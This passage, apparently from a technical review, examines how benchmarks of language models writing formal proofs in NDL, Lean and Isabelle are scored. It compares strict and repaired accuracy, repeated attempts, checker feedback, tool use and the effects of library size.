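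More repairs do not necessarily lead to more passing proofs. The checker made 1,198 repairs to GPT-4o's proofs, but only about 20 more proofs passed as a result. It made 79 repairs to GPT-5.2's proofs, and about 56 more passed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that a strong model's proof often needs only a minor correction, whereas a weak model's proof usually has deeper faults as well.

The paper's text credits DeepSeek-R1-0528 with more than 2,500 repairs, or 6.93 per proof, but its table lists 2,284 for that model, or 5.71 per proof. In the table, the rate of 6.93 belongs to Hermes 4, an open model from Nous Research, with 2,770 repairs. The text probably names the wrong model, since its figure for o4-mini, 2.53 per proof, agrees with the table.

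The researchers were also lenient before any proof reached the checker. When a model returned malformed output, they often reran the problem, typically at least three times for models that frequently returned it, such as Grok-4. Strict accuracy can therefore include proofs from reruns. The number of reruns varied by model, so close comparisons between models are less certain.

### Longer proofs and simpler rules

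On harder problems, corrected and strict accuracy can differ so much that they seem to come from different models. PL2, the faulty-circuit task, needs much longer proofs than PL1, and PL3 uses NDL0, in which steps don't include rule names. Each cell gives corrected accuracy, then strict accuracy.

| Model | PL1 | PL2 | PL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 92% | 94% / 44% | 72% / 67% |
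| GPT-5.2 | 98% / 84% | 87% / 12% | 53% / 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% / 78% | 82% / 3% | 46% / 41% |
| Grok-4 | 85% / 59% | 26% / 1% | 48% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% / 93% | 14% / 10% | 44% / 41% |

On PL2, GPT-5.1 trails Claude Opus 4.5 by seven points before repairs and leads it by 68 points after them. GPT-5.1 usually finds the argument, but only about six of its 200 proofs were flawless. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom finds the argument, but most of the proofs it gets right need no repair.

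Much of the collapse comes from the length of the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that PL2 proofs are about ten times as long as PL1 proofs, so there are many more chances to make a mistake. They also report how many repairs each model needed per 100 lines it wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 needed the fewest, at 3.9, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 5.7 and GPT-5.2 with 7.6, while DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 52.

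Almost half of the PL2 proofs that Gemini got right contained no small errors. If these errors fell at random, only about 3% of its 60-line proofs would be free of them, so they must cluster in certain proofs. That would happen if a model made the same mistake every time it used a particular rule.

The gaps nearly disappear on PL3, where proofs have no rule names to get wrong and the checker has little to repair except syntax. GPT-5.1's clean share is 0.04 on PL2 and 0.89 on PL3. The problems also differ, so the simpler language may not explain all of the improvement. But most of the repairs to the PL2 proofs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were for misused rules, which is consistent with rule names accounting for most of the points these models lost. A designer who dislikes repairs could therefore choose a language with less to get wrong, though in NDL0 this means that a solver does more of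 the logic.

One reason Arkoudas and Batzoglou give for the forgiving checker is that, without it, many models would score too low to be told apart. These results support that argument for PL2, where 21 of the 24 models have a strict accuracy of 6% or less, but not for PL1. Their own measure of separation is the average difference between two models' scores, which is 34 points for corrected accuracy on PL1. The same calculation with the strict scores gives about 31. For the four best models, the average difference is about one point after repairs and nine before them, so the strict checker is better for comparing the leaders on easy problems.

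### The errors that remain

When a proof fails even the forgiving checker, its first recorded error helps show why. Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort these errors into six kinds.

| First error | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax beyond repair | An `assume` block with only comments inside |
| Unavailable formula | Citing A before deriving it |
| Malformed use of a rule | Modus tollens on B ==> A and ~B |
| Malformed assumption | `assume A_and_B`, with a made-up name in place of a formula |
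| Wrong conclusion | A valid proof of something other than the goal |
| Undefined name | Citing `premise-1` in a problem without premises |

On PL1, syntax accounts for a minority of first errors in most models, and for none of Claude Opus 4.5's. Stronger models have a larger share of first errors in logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that models first learn to imitate the shape of a proof, then learn to obey the syntax, and only after that are limited by their reasoning. This order is plausible, but the best models fail so few PL1 problems that there is little evidence for the last stage.

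Forgiving a proof's first error may not make the proof valid, because later steps may also be wrong. The researchers read 30 of GPT-5's PL3 proofs that had failed on syntax and found that most contained logical errors further down. One proof derived A8 from "A8 or not A6" and "not A6". The second formula makes the first true whether or not A8 is true, so A8 does not follow.

Some errors are counted as syntax errors when the model actually gave up or reasoned badly. On PL3, o3 has more than three times as many syntax errors as logical ones, but in many cases it had given up and returned an empty proof, which the checker can't parse. GPT-5.2 once decided that a provable goal was unprovable and submitted only comments describing a supposed counterexample. This serious reasoning error was counted as a syntax error. Counts of first errors can therefore make models look worse at notation, and better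 at logic, than they are.

### Whether a slip is a failure of reasoning

Supporters of corrected accuracy can appeal to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, whose results can depend on the format of the prompt or the required form of the answer. In one of its examples, a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief, a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers.

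Arkoudas and Batzoglou make the same case for NDL. The models had seen almost none of it in training, and even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in their first few proofs in a new notation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that models and people should face similar extra demands when they are compared. A logician would normally practise before an exam in a new notation. ProofGrid's models get a few worked examples before writing proofs, so comparing their strict scores with those of a practised person would be unfair.

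Extra demands may also be harder for weak models than for strong ones, just as they are harder for young children than for older people. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that this happens in tests of language. ProofGrid's results only partly fit this pattern. Under the strict checker, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the weakest models on PL1, loses three quarters of its corrected score, while Claude Opus 4.5 loses 6%. But GPT-4o, the weakest model, loses a third, the same share as GPT-5.

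Arkoudas and Batzoglou also make a good case against forgiving small errors. The prompt explains all of NDL, and its braces and semicolons work as they do in programming languages that every model has seen extensively. Psychologists call using a skill in a very similar setting near transfer, as when someone who has only driven a Toyota drives a Honda. Doubled semicolons and unclosed brackets look like failures of near transfer. A model that can't follow a few clear rules with examples has arguably failed at reasoning in a broad sense, even if its logic is sound.

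This objection applies especially to ProofGrid because its designers deliberately chose an unfamiliar language and describe understanding the rules as the first step of any test of fluid reasoning. Under the forgiving checker, many failures at that step don't count, so the benchmark no longer measures part of what they set out to measure.

Some of the excused errors may also reflect an incomplete understanding of the rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote `C BY left-and on (A & C)`, although C is on the right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models have learned what such rules are for, which is getting a piece out of an "and" formula, without learning exactly what each one does. They add that mathematics demands precision. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the argument about competence also applies to high scores, which don't prove competence if shallow shortcuts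 could have produced them. The forgiving checker leaves some room for shortcuts, because a model that chose between `left-and` and `right-and` at random would lose no points.

Still, these slips are different from errors of logic. When DeepSeek-R1-0528 derives C from "A and C", the conclusion follows and only the label is wrong. Grok-4 makes a logical error when it applies modus tollens to the wrong pair of formulas, because the conclusion doesn't follow under any label. Corrected accuracy distinguishes these two kinds of error, so it is the better estimate of whether a model can find a valid argument, though it doesn't measure whether the model can carry out the whole task.

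Graders of proofs in English face a similar choice when a model abandons one approach and then gives a correct proof. Human graders mark the final argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that an automatic grader, ProofGrader, also counted the abandoned attempts and gave some of these correct proofs scores near zero.

ProofGrid's checker is just as strict. Mistral Magistral often includes exploratory reasoning in its proofs. In one proof, it used C to derive a contradiction, noted in a comment on the same line that C wasn't available, and continued. A human reader could skip such a step, but doing so automatically would require guessing which steps the model had abandoned. Since the task asks for a finished proof, it is reasonable not to try.

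### Which score to use

Strict accuracy is the right score when someone will use the proofs without correcting them, for example in a system that verifies software automatically. Such a system rejects a proof that misnames a rule, even if the idea behind the proof is good. For this use, the relevant score for GPT-5.1 on PL2 is its strict accuracy of 3%.

Corrected accuracy is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can find arguments at all, especially long ones. The corrected figure of 82% may also be the better guide for a developer who plans to train a model on the language, because Arkoudas and Batzoglou expect such training to reduce the slips. A model that already finds the right arguments would then have less left to learn.

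A benchmark should publish both strict and corrected scores, because neither can be worked out from the other. Claude Opus 4.5 has a strict score of 10% and a corrected score of 14% on PL2, while GPT-5.1 has 3% and 82%.

The list of repairs should be reported with the scores, since corrected accuracy depends on it. Some scores would rise if the checker accepted DeepSeek Reasoner's case analysis, and many would fall if it stopped repairing `left-and` used in place of `right-and`. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built the list around common errors that are easy to detect, so a model that makes unusual errors may benefit less. They describe the main repairs, count them for each model and publish the code.

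A third score, after syntax repairs alone, would be useful. Of the 467 repairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro's PL1 proofs, 176 were for syntax and 291 for misused rules. If only syntax errors were forgiven, its accuracy would be somewhere between 60% and 94%. The repair counts can't narrow that range, because one proof may need both kinds of repair.

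## Whether the checker may help the model

ProofGrid's forgiving checker repairs small errors after the model has finished, without reporting them to the model. ProofBench gives the model Lean's error messages, and the model has to correct the proof itself. A tester can also give no feedback, have the model attempt the same problem several times from the start, and count it as solved if any attempt passes.

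Suppose a model writes `h2 h`, the mistake from the first section that skips B. A grader that repaired this would have to write `h2 (h1 h)`, supplying the missing step itself. With checker feedback, Lean's error message shows that `h2` needs a proof of B, but the model must still work out how to construct one. In a fresh attempt without feedback, the model has only the theorem to work from and may make the same mistake again.

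### Why repeated attempts help less than expected

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines a benchmark's pass@k as the average of this chance over all its problems. The average depends heavily on how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10%, but Model A has a 10% chance on every problem, while Model B has a 50% chance on one problem in five and no chance on the rest.

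| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 16 | 81% | 20% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 20% |

Real models are more like B. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-style problems in Lean. The model succeeded in 4.6% of the attempts but solved only six of the problems. If its chance of success had been 4.6% per attempt on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved all 30.

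A failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard for the model and that the next attempt will fail too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that, on any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Over a whole benchmark, the failure rate can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough problems have success rates close to zero.

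Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fix, Not Just Resample* that a model's attempts at the same problem also cluster around what it already tends to write. A proof of an unusual kind may never turn up within a realistic budget. An error message might help because it gives the model new information.

### Revising a proof or starting again

First, Rabe and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Baldur*. They trained Minerva, a language model for mathematics, to write whole proofs in Isabelle, then trained a second copy to repair the failures. The repair model received the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message. In one example, the failed proof used induction on a set without first separating the finite case from the infinite one, and Isabelle reported that it could not determine which induction rule to use.

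On 6,336 theorems, one repair after one attempt proved 266 more (4.2%), but a second fresh attempt would also have proved some of these. When First and colleagues gave both methods 16 samples per theorem, repair proved 36.3% of the theorems and fresh attempts proved 34.8%. A repair model that saw the failed proof without the error message did no better than fresh attempts, so the small gain seems to have come from the message. Raising the number of fresh attempts to 64 brought a larger gain, to 40.7%, but took four times as much compute.

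In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) later released 260,000 training examples specifically for proof repair. Each has a failed proof, Lean's messages and a correction.

Two studies from October 2026 reach different conclusions about whether repairing a failed proof works better than starting again. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took hard miniF2F problems that a model had already failed and varied what the next prompt contained. Each model had four attempts under each condition.

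| Added to the theorem and the instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

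Each model did worse when its prompt included its own failed proof, apparently because it copied the proof. Qwen reproduced the failed proof in 17% of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. Adding the correct error message raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40, but this was still no better than starting over without the failed proof. Most of the gain came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an outdated version of Lean, so the message mainly helped Qwen detect that it was using the wrong version.

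Li and Li also ran a longer test with up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, in which failed proofs and messages accumulated in the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of these runs, compared with 75.3% when each attempt started fresh. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% and 62.8% respectively, but with so few problems this difference could be chance. Repair also required much longer prompts. Qwen's averaged about 9,100 tokens with the history and 115 without it.

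Deng and colleagues had more success by repairing single steps. Their search program gets several candidate tactics from a small model at each point in a proof. When Lean rejects one, a larger model trained for repair receives the tactic, the current proof state and the error message, and proposes a replacement. With eight candidates at each point, allowing one repair per tactic raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 38.7%. Further repairs added almost nothing. The repair model fixed 14.6% of the tactics that had made no progress but only 1.8% of those that had failed with a type mismatch, an error that usually requires a different approach.

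Repair takes time, so Deng and colleagues also compared the two versions at equal time per theorem, and the version with repair still proved more theorems at nearly every time limit. But both versions had the same number of candidates, and a tester could spend the extra time on more candidates instead. Five candidates with one repair proved 33.5% of the theorems in an average of 192 seconds, while eight candidates without repair proved 34.8% in 201 seconds. The researchers warn that timeouts distort these averages, but the figures give no clear reason to prefer repair to trying more candidates.

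The two studies are compatible if error messages help models fix local mistakes but do little to help them repair a bad plan. The benefit also depends on the model. On the 30 olympiad problems, Kung and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro make one attempt and up to 20 revisions. It solved 11 problems, compared with six in 128 fresh attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model specialised in Lean, solved two with revisions and three without. Using an error message to change approach may require general abilities that specialised provers lack, though the numbers are small. Li and Li tested two fairly small models, with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off, so their results may not hold for the strongest models.

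### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Checker feedback made a much larger difference in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026). Wang, Miltner and Chen asked five models to write machine-checkable proofs that a rewritten program does the same thing as the original. Someone has to check this whenever a model rewrites a program to make it faster.

Each step of such a proof is a claim about a piece of one program and a piece of the other. Suppose the first program adds 1 to x while the second adds 2 to y. If y = 2x beforehand, then y = 2x still holds afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1). The model has to choose the pieces and the relations between them, then combine the claims into a proof about the whole programs. For a loop, it must find a relation that still holds after every pass.

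The models write these proofs as plain text, without a proof assistant. One program checks that each step follows the rules, and a solver called cvc5 checks the logic that connects the steps, such as whether the result of one claim provides what the next claim requires.

Wang and colleagues invented two small languages to limit the help a model gets from familiar programming habits. One uses unusual symbols, such as □ for addition. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop repeats while its condition is false. Each language has 100 pairs of equivalent programs. A model that always answered "equivalent" would therefore get a perfect verdict score, so the verdicts are weak evidence of understanding.

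| Model | Correct verdict | Proof accepted, no feedback | Proof accepted, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% |

The table combines the two languages. Within a single language, every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs, while proof acceptance without feedback ranged from 36% to 94%. A verdict can reveal little about a model's ability to write proofs, and Qwen is the clearest example. It gave the right verdict on 97% of the pairs and usually predicted both programs' outputs correctly for a given input, but it had the fewest accepted proofs.

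"Feedback" in this study covers more than error messages. A model could first correct a response that the checker couldn't read. It then tried to prove, one at a time, the claims it had left as assumptions. Finally, it could revise the whole proof up to twice, using a list of the remaining problems. The best version counted. The study didn't compare this process with the same number of fresh attempts, so its results don't show how much of the rise from 56.4% to 79.7% came from the messages.

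Some kinds of failure were easier to recover from than others.

| First problem in the rejected proof | Proofs | Accepted after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The checker could not read the response | 170 | 126 (74%) |
| It rejected a step, such as a misapplied rule | 159 | 125 (79%) |
| A claim or connection failed its logical check | 61 | 35 (57%) |
| The proof reached the wrong goal | 46 | 17 (37%) |

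Many of the recoveries thus came from fixing malformed responses. Opus 5.5 gained the most from feedback. Of its 200 first responses, 58 were malformed, while each kind of invalid step appeared in at most seven. For such a model, feedback works much like ProofGrid's syntax repairs, except that the model makes the corrections.

The process also damaged some good proofs. The recovered proofs in the table total 303, but the number accepted rose by only 233, from 564 to 797, so 70 proofs that had passed at first must have ended up rejected. A likely cause is the stage at which models replaced their assumptions with proofs, which could introduce new errors.

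### How much the solver does

An accepted proof in this study may contain assumptions if cvc5 finds them valid. A model can even assume that the two programs are equivalent and leave the whole proof to the solver. ProofGrid had the same problem with NDL0, where models cited every premise and went straight to the goal until the designers limited each step.

Wang and colleagues allow such proofs but measure how much the model contributed. They count the statements in the two programs, such as assignments and loops, and calculate the share that falls inside a remaining assumption. This share ranges from 0%, when the model has derived everything, to 100%, when it has derived nothing.

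GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both ended with accepted proofs on 146 tasks. On these tasks, Sol assumed 6.61% of the statements without proof, and Luna assumed 76.62%. Sol produced 93 proofs with no assumptions, and Luna produced two. In one pair, Sol proved that a condition with its branches swapped had the same effect in both programs, while Luna assumed that the entire loop bodies matched.

Without this measure, some results would be misleading. Luna's first proofs passed more often on the pairs designed to be more complex (50%) than on the simplest (28.6%), but 20 of its 29 successes on the most complex pairs derived nothing. With feedback, GLM-5.3's assumed share fell from 77% to 23%, while Luna and Qwen still left about three quarters to the solver.

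Passing the solver's check is also weaker evidence than a proof. The solver normally works with 16-bit numbers and follows each loop for a limited number of passes, so it could miss a difference that appears only later. Still, it is more reliable than the models. When Wang and colleagues asked models to assess claims from the models' own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted.

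### Planning with Lean's help

LEAP, a system built by Kung and colleagues, uses a program to organise the work of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no extra training in Lean. Given a theorem, the model first writes a proof in English, then translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.

If that fails, the model plans a proof that uses smaller lemmas. It writes this proof in Lean, with the lemmas' own proofs left as `sorry`, and Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. The model then judges whether the lemmas are easier than the original theorem, and the process repeats for each lemma. LEAP stores every lemma in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan can be used in others.

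The review matters because Lean accepts circular plans as well as useful ones. When the researchers removed the review, the system failed all eight runs on a hard Putnam problem it had previously solved. In one of its plans, the model unfolded definitions to create a lemma, then folded them back and proposed to prove the statement it had started with. Lean accepted this plan because a statement follows from itself.

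The researchers tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had formalised, half basic and half advanced. Every row below uses the same underlying model. Numina is another system that lets a model work with Lean.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro with | Basic, solved of 30 | Advanced, solved of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 fresh attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Numina, two runs | 13 | 7 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 |
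| LEAP, two runs | 25 | 17 |

Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10% to 70%. The starting score, seven problems out of 60, is nearer 12%, but the improvement is large either way. The gap was wider on the 2025 Putnam exam, where Gemini solved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each and LEAP solved all twelve.

Error messages account for only part of LEAP's improvement over Gemini alone. With them, Gemini solved 11 basic problems instead of six, while the complete system solved 25. The rest of the gain came from planning, splitting the goal and reusing lemmas. The model did the planning, but the researchers decided when it should plan and what it should remember, so the 70% is a score for LEAP rather than for Gemini alone.

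### One attempt or a conversation with the checker

The best reason to allow only one attempt is that the result then reflects what the model can do without the checker's help. A model that confuses `left-and` with `right-and` could try one, read the error and switch to the other without understanding either. More feedback allows more of this trial and error. When a prover calls Lean tens of thousands of times for one proof, as Aleph Prover did, its success reflects the budget as much as the model's reasoning. Single attempts also take little compute and are easy to repeat and compare.

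People who use Lean, however, see the remaining goals and any errors in the editor as they type, and nobody thinks less of the finished proof. A benchmark that withholds this help tests a skill that hardly anyone needs. It can also badly underestimate what a model can do in practice. For example, Gemini's score of zero on the Putnam exam gave no sign that the same model could produce all twelve proofs.

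How much a single attempt reveals depends on whether the model has the information it needs to check its own work. ProofGrid's prompt contains every rule of NDL, so a careful model can check its proof line by line and find a misapplied rule without help. Mathlib is far too large to fit in a prompt and changes constantly, so a model with a sound argument may still not know the current name of a lemma, which only Lean or a search of the library can confirm. Single attempts therefore make sense for small languages, but in Lean they measure recall of the library more than most testers intend.

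Feedback could still be a useful addition to ProofGrid, because a single attempt can't distinguish a model that would stop misreading a rule after one error message from a model that would keep making the mistake. Learning about a new language from an error message is close to the fluid reasoning that the benchmark is meant to measure.

### What has to accompany a score

Scores with the same label, such as "pass@32", can come from tests run in different ways. *OProver* (2026) reports pass@32 for a prover with 8 billion parameters in two settings. In the first, the model writes 32 proofs without revising them. In the second, it also uses Lean's messages to revise proofs over several rounds. The model scores 5.7% on PutnamBench in the first setting and 9.0% in the second.

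Rankings can mix settings too. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) lists models that write a whole proof alone in the same column as systems that consult Lean during a search. One version of DeepSeek-Prover appears twice, at 11.25% by itself and 16.56% with a search added. A reader who took the column as a ranking of models would mistake that gap for a difference in skill.

For two scores to be comparable, testers need to state at least four things:

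- **Attempts:** how many fresh attempts the model had, whether one success was enough, and whether the testers reran any failures.
- **Feedback:** what the checker returned, how many revisions it allowed, and whether earlier failed proofs stayed in the prompt.
- **Tools:** whether the model could search a library or the web, call a solver or use another model, and how much of the proof these tools supplied.
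- **Tokens:** how much text the model read and wrote, along with any limit on time or money.

The token count should include what the model reads. In the study by Li and Li, Qwen's repairs scored 26 points lower than fresh attempts at 200,000 total tokens. When the researchers counted only the tokens Qwen wrote, with a limit of 20,000, the two methods did equally well. A tester who wants to show that feedback helps should therefore also report how well fresh attempts do with the same total number of tokens.

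## How much of a score is knowledge of the language and the mathematics

Two models can have the same attempts, feedback and token budget and still score differently because one was trained on more Lean code. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider this a basic flaw in Lean benchmarks. Lean has thousands of tactics and lemmas, a module system, and complicated rules for filling in what the user leaves out. A prompt can explain NDL, but they argue that no prompt can teach a language of Lean's size. A model without heavy training on Lean code is therefore unlikely to do well, however well it reasons. The problems in these benchmarks also require knowledge of mathematics.

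Arkoudas and Batzoglou also argue that the length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of how much reasoning it took. The A-B-C example from the first section takes one word with `tauto`, six lines in natural deduction and seven lines from two axioms. Complexity theory measures programs by counting the basic steps of a simple standard machine, and one could measure proofs similarly by expanding every tactic call into the steps of one low-level system. They accept that this would give a definite number but doubt it would match what people mean by depth. An argument that a mathematician sees as two steps may expand into thousands, mostly to deal with side conditions. A problem that people find very hard may also have a short brute-force proof.

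The ProofGrid paper's comparison of 33 benchmarks lists no depth for miniF2F and a depth of more than 100 for ProofGrid. But the objection also applies to part of ProofGrid, since a solver may do a lot of work inside a single NDL0 step.

### Two replies

One reply is that mathematical knowledge is part of mathematical reasoning, since someone who recognises that a known theorem settles a question has reasoned well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou agree that such shortcuts are invaluable in practice, and object to them only in tests meant to isolate reasoning ability. Knowledge belongs in the score if a benchmark is meant to show whether a model can do mathematics, but it makes it harder to tell which of two models trained on different data reasons better.

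The other reply is that general models now know Lean well. Three general-purpose Claude models have perfect scores on ProofBench, so unfamiliarity with Lean no longer holds them back on that kind of problem. This weakens the objection for the strongest models, but they presumably know Lean because they have seen so much of it, so a low score from a model with less exposure is still hard to interpret.

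### Prose and Lean on CAM-Bench

If Lean itself is a serious obstacle, models should solve many more problems in prose than in Lean. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both. It turned 778 textbook exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis into Lean files with a total of 1,000 theorems. Such exercises often rely on definitions and conventions from earlier in the book, so an automated process first recovered and added them. A file counts as solved only if the model proves every theorem in it.

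The models solved between 70.0% and 83.8% of the problems in prose on one attempt. Their Lean scores were far lower, even with 32 attempts.

| System | Setting | Solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 attempts, no tools | 2.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 attempts, no tools | 11.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 attempts, no tools | 18.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 attempts, no tools | 19.28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 attempts, no tools | 19.67% |
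| GPT-5.4 as an agent | Lean tools and error messages | 44.00% |
| Aristotle | Sample of 200 files, up to 8 hours each | 62.5% |
| M2F | Sample of 200 files, up to 8 hours each | 71.5% |

Lenient grading of the prose answers could explain some of the gap. If the grading was as lenient as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on AdvancedMathBench, where it accepted about half of the invalid proofs, prose scores of 70.0% and 83.8% would mean that about 44% and 76% of the answers were correct. Even 44% is more than twice the best Lean score without tools.

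The number of tokens probably matters too. Without tools, the models used between 0.26 and 0.70 million tokens per problem. If that covers all 32 attempts, each attempt had only about 8,000 to 22,000 tokens, which is very little for a Lean proof. The GPT-5.4 agent used about 1.96 million tokens per problem and also received Lean's error messages, so its rise from 11.70% to 44.00% can't be attributed to the messages alone.

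Long and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, allowing more than one cause per failure. Without tools, 72.6% of failed proofs had trouble with Lean's library, 71.5% with breaking the proof into parts, and 50.8% with Lean's strict types. The library figure combines two problems. A model that invents the name of a lemma doesn't know Mathlib well enough, which is what Arkoudas and Batzoglou have in mind. But the result the model needs may also be missing from Mathlib, and knowing Lean better won't supply it.

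M2F's 71.5% falls within the range of the prose scores. M2F is a different system, tested on a sample, so this doesn't prove that the gap would close for any particular model. It does show that a system with enough time and feedback can prove most of these theorems in Lean, so the 20% scores reflect the test conditions more than the mathematics.

### Building what the library lacks

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems chosen to go beyond Mathlib. Its 341 tasks come from 24 textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources on subjects from probability to algebraic geometry. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements and the definitions needed to state them. The model gets these and the source's proof in English. It can search Mathlib, run Lean and add its own definitions and lemmas, with a limit of $200 per task.

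The table shows the total for each model and the results for three of the sources.

| Model | All tasks (341) | High-dimensional statistics (25) | Elliptic curves (27) | Tensor categories (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 25 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 24 | 5 | 4 |
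| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 21 | 4 | 2 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the missing definitions and lemmas. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, 92.9% use extra lemmas and 73.3% introduce new definitions. These lemmas and definitions make up 94% of the code that the finished proofs depend on.

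The models don't specialise in different fields, since a source that is hard for one is generally hard for the others. But scores still vary greatly by field. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 statistics tasks, and none solved more than 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. Mathlib may cover more of what the statistics proofs need, in which case the elliptic curve tasks are harder because more definitions are missing.

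In AutoformBench, the longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer of the nine models solved that task (correlation −0.84). Length is therefore a good guide to difficulty when the solutions are all by one model and in one language. It may not reflect depth of reasoning, though, because a long solution can consist of many routine lemmas.

A model can know Lean quite well and still score very low without tools. On the 230 tasks with a single theorem to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with tools but only six when it had to answer at once without them. Astra's solutions to such tasks have a median length of about 270 lines. If a model got each line right 99% of the time, with independent errors, only about 7% of its proofs of that length would be free of mistakes.

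The Mathlib search tool made little difference. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, Sol solved 44 without it and 43 or 44 with it. The models could still look through the library's files, so this doesn't show that they had memorized all the lemma names. Without any way to run Lean, however, Sol solved four tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one.

Removing the textbook proof made almost no difference either. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the mathematics the models already know. If they are right, the result supports Arkoudas and Batzoglou on one point, because a model that already knows an argument isn't being tested on finding it. The models differ on AutoformBench mainly in how well they can write known mathematics in Lean.

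Building a theory from first principles is a useful skill that easier benchmarks can miss. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) argues that many evaluations hide the difficulty of this work by relying on mature libraries such as Mathlib. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95% on ProofBench, which includes only problems that Mathlib already supports, but solved 53% of the AutoformBench tasks.

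### A smaller language for Isabelle

A designer who accepts the objection to large proof languages can still use an established checker. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IsaMini*, kept Isabelle's kernel but replaced Isar, the language in which people write the proofs. Isar imitates mathematical prose. It has more than 29 commands, including linking words such as `hence`, `also` and `moreover`, and it uses pronouns such as `this`. Although "also" and "moreover" mean nearly the same thing in English, Isar uses `moreover` to collect facts for later use and `also` to chain them together, as in deriving a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c.

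The replacement, MiniLang, has 16 commands. Five are for the structure of a proof, eight are for common operations such as induction, and three are for compatibility with Isar. It drops the linking words and pronouns, so a step refers to earlier facts by name. Here are two steps from a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, with the names changed:

```
Isar:
  hence "2 dvd a^2" by ATP
  hence "2 dvd a" by ATP

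MiniLang:
  HAVE L2: "2 dvd a^2" END WITH L1
  HAVE L3: "2 dvd a" END WITH L2
```

Here `dvd` means "divides" and `ATP` stands for a call to an automated prover. In Isar, `hence` passes on the fact just proved without naming it. In MiniLang, `WITH` names the fact, and `END` calls an improved version of Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for finding proofs automatically.

No MiniLang proofs existed to train on, so the researchers wrote a program that translated about 85% of the proofs in Isabelle's main public archive. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on each language and tested them on 2,962 theorems. These are the results for one of the models, with one attempt per theorem:

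| Language | Without the improved prover | With the improved prover |
|---|---|---|
| Isar | 40.2% | 63.9% |
| MiniLang | 35.5% | 69.1% |

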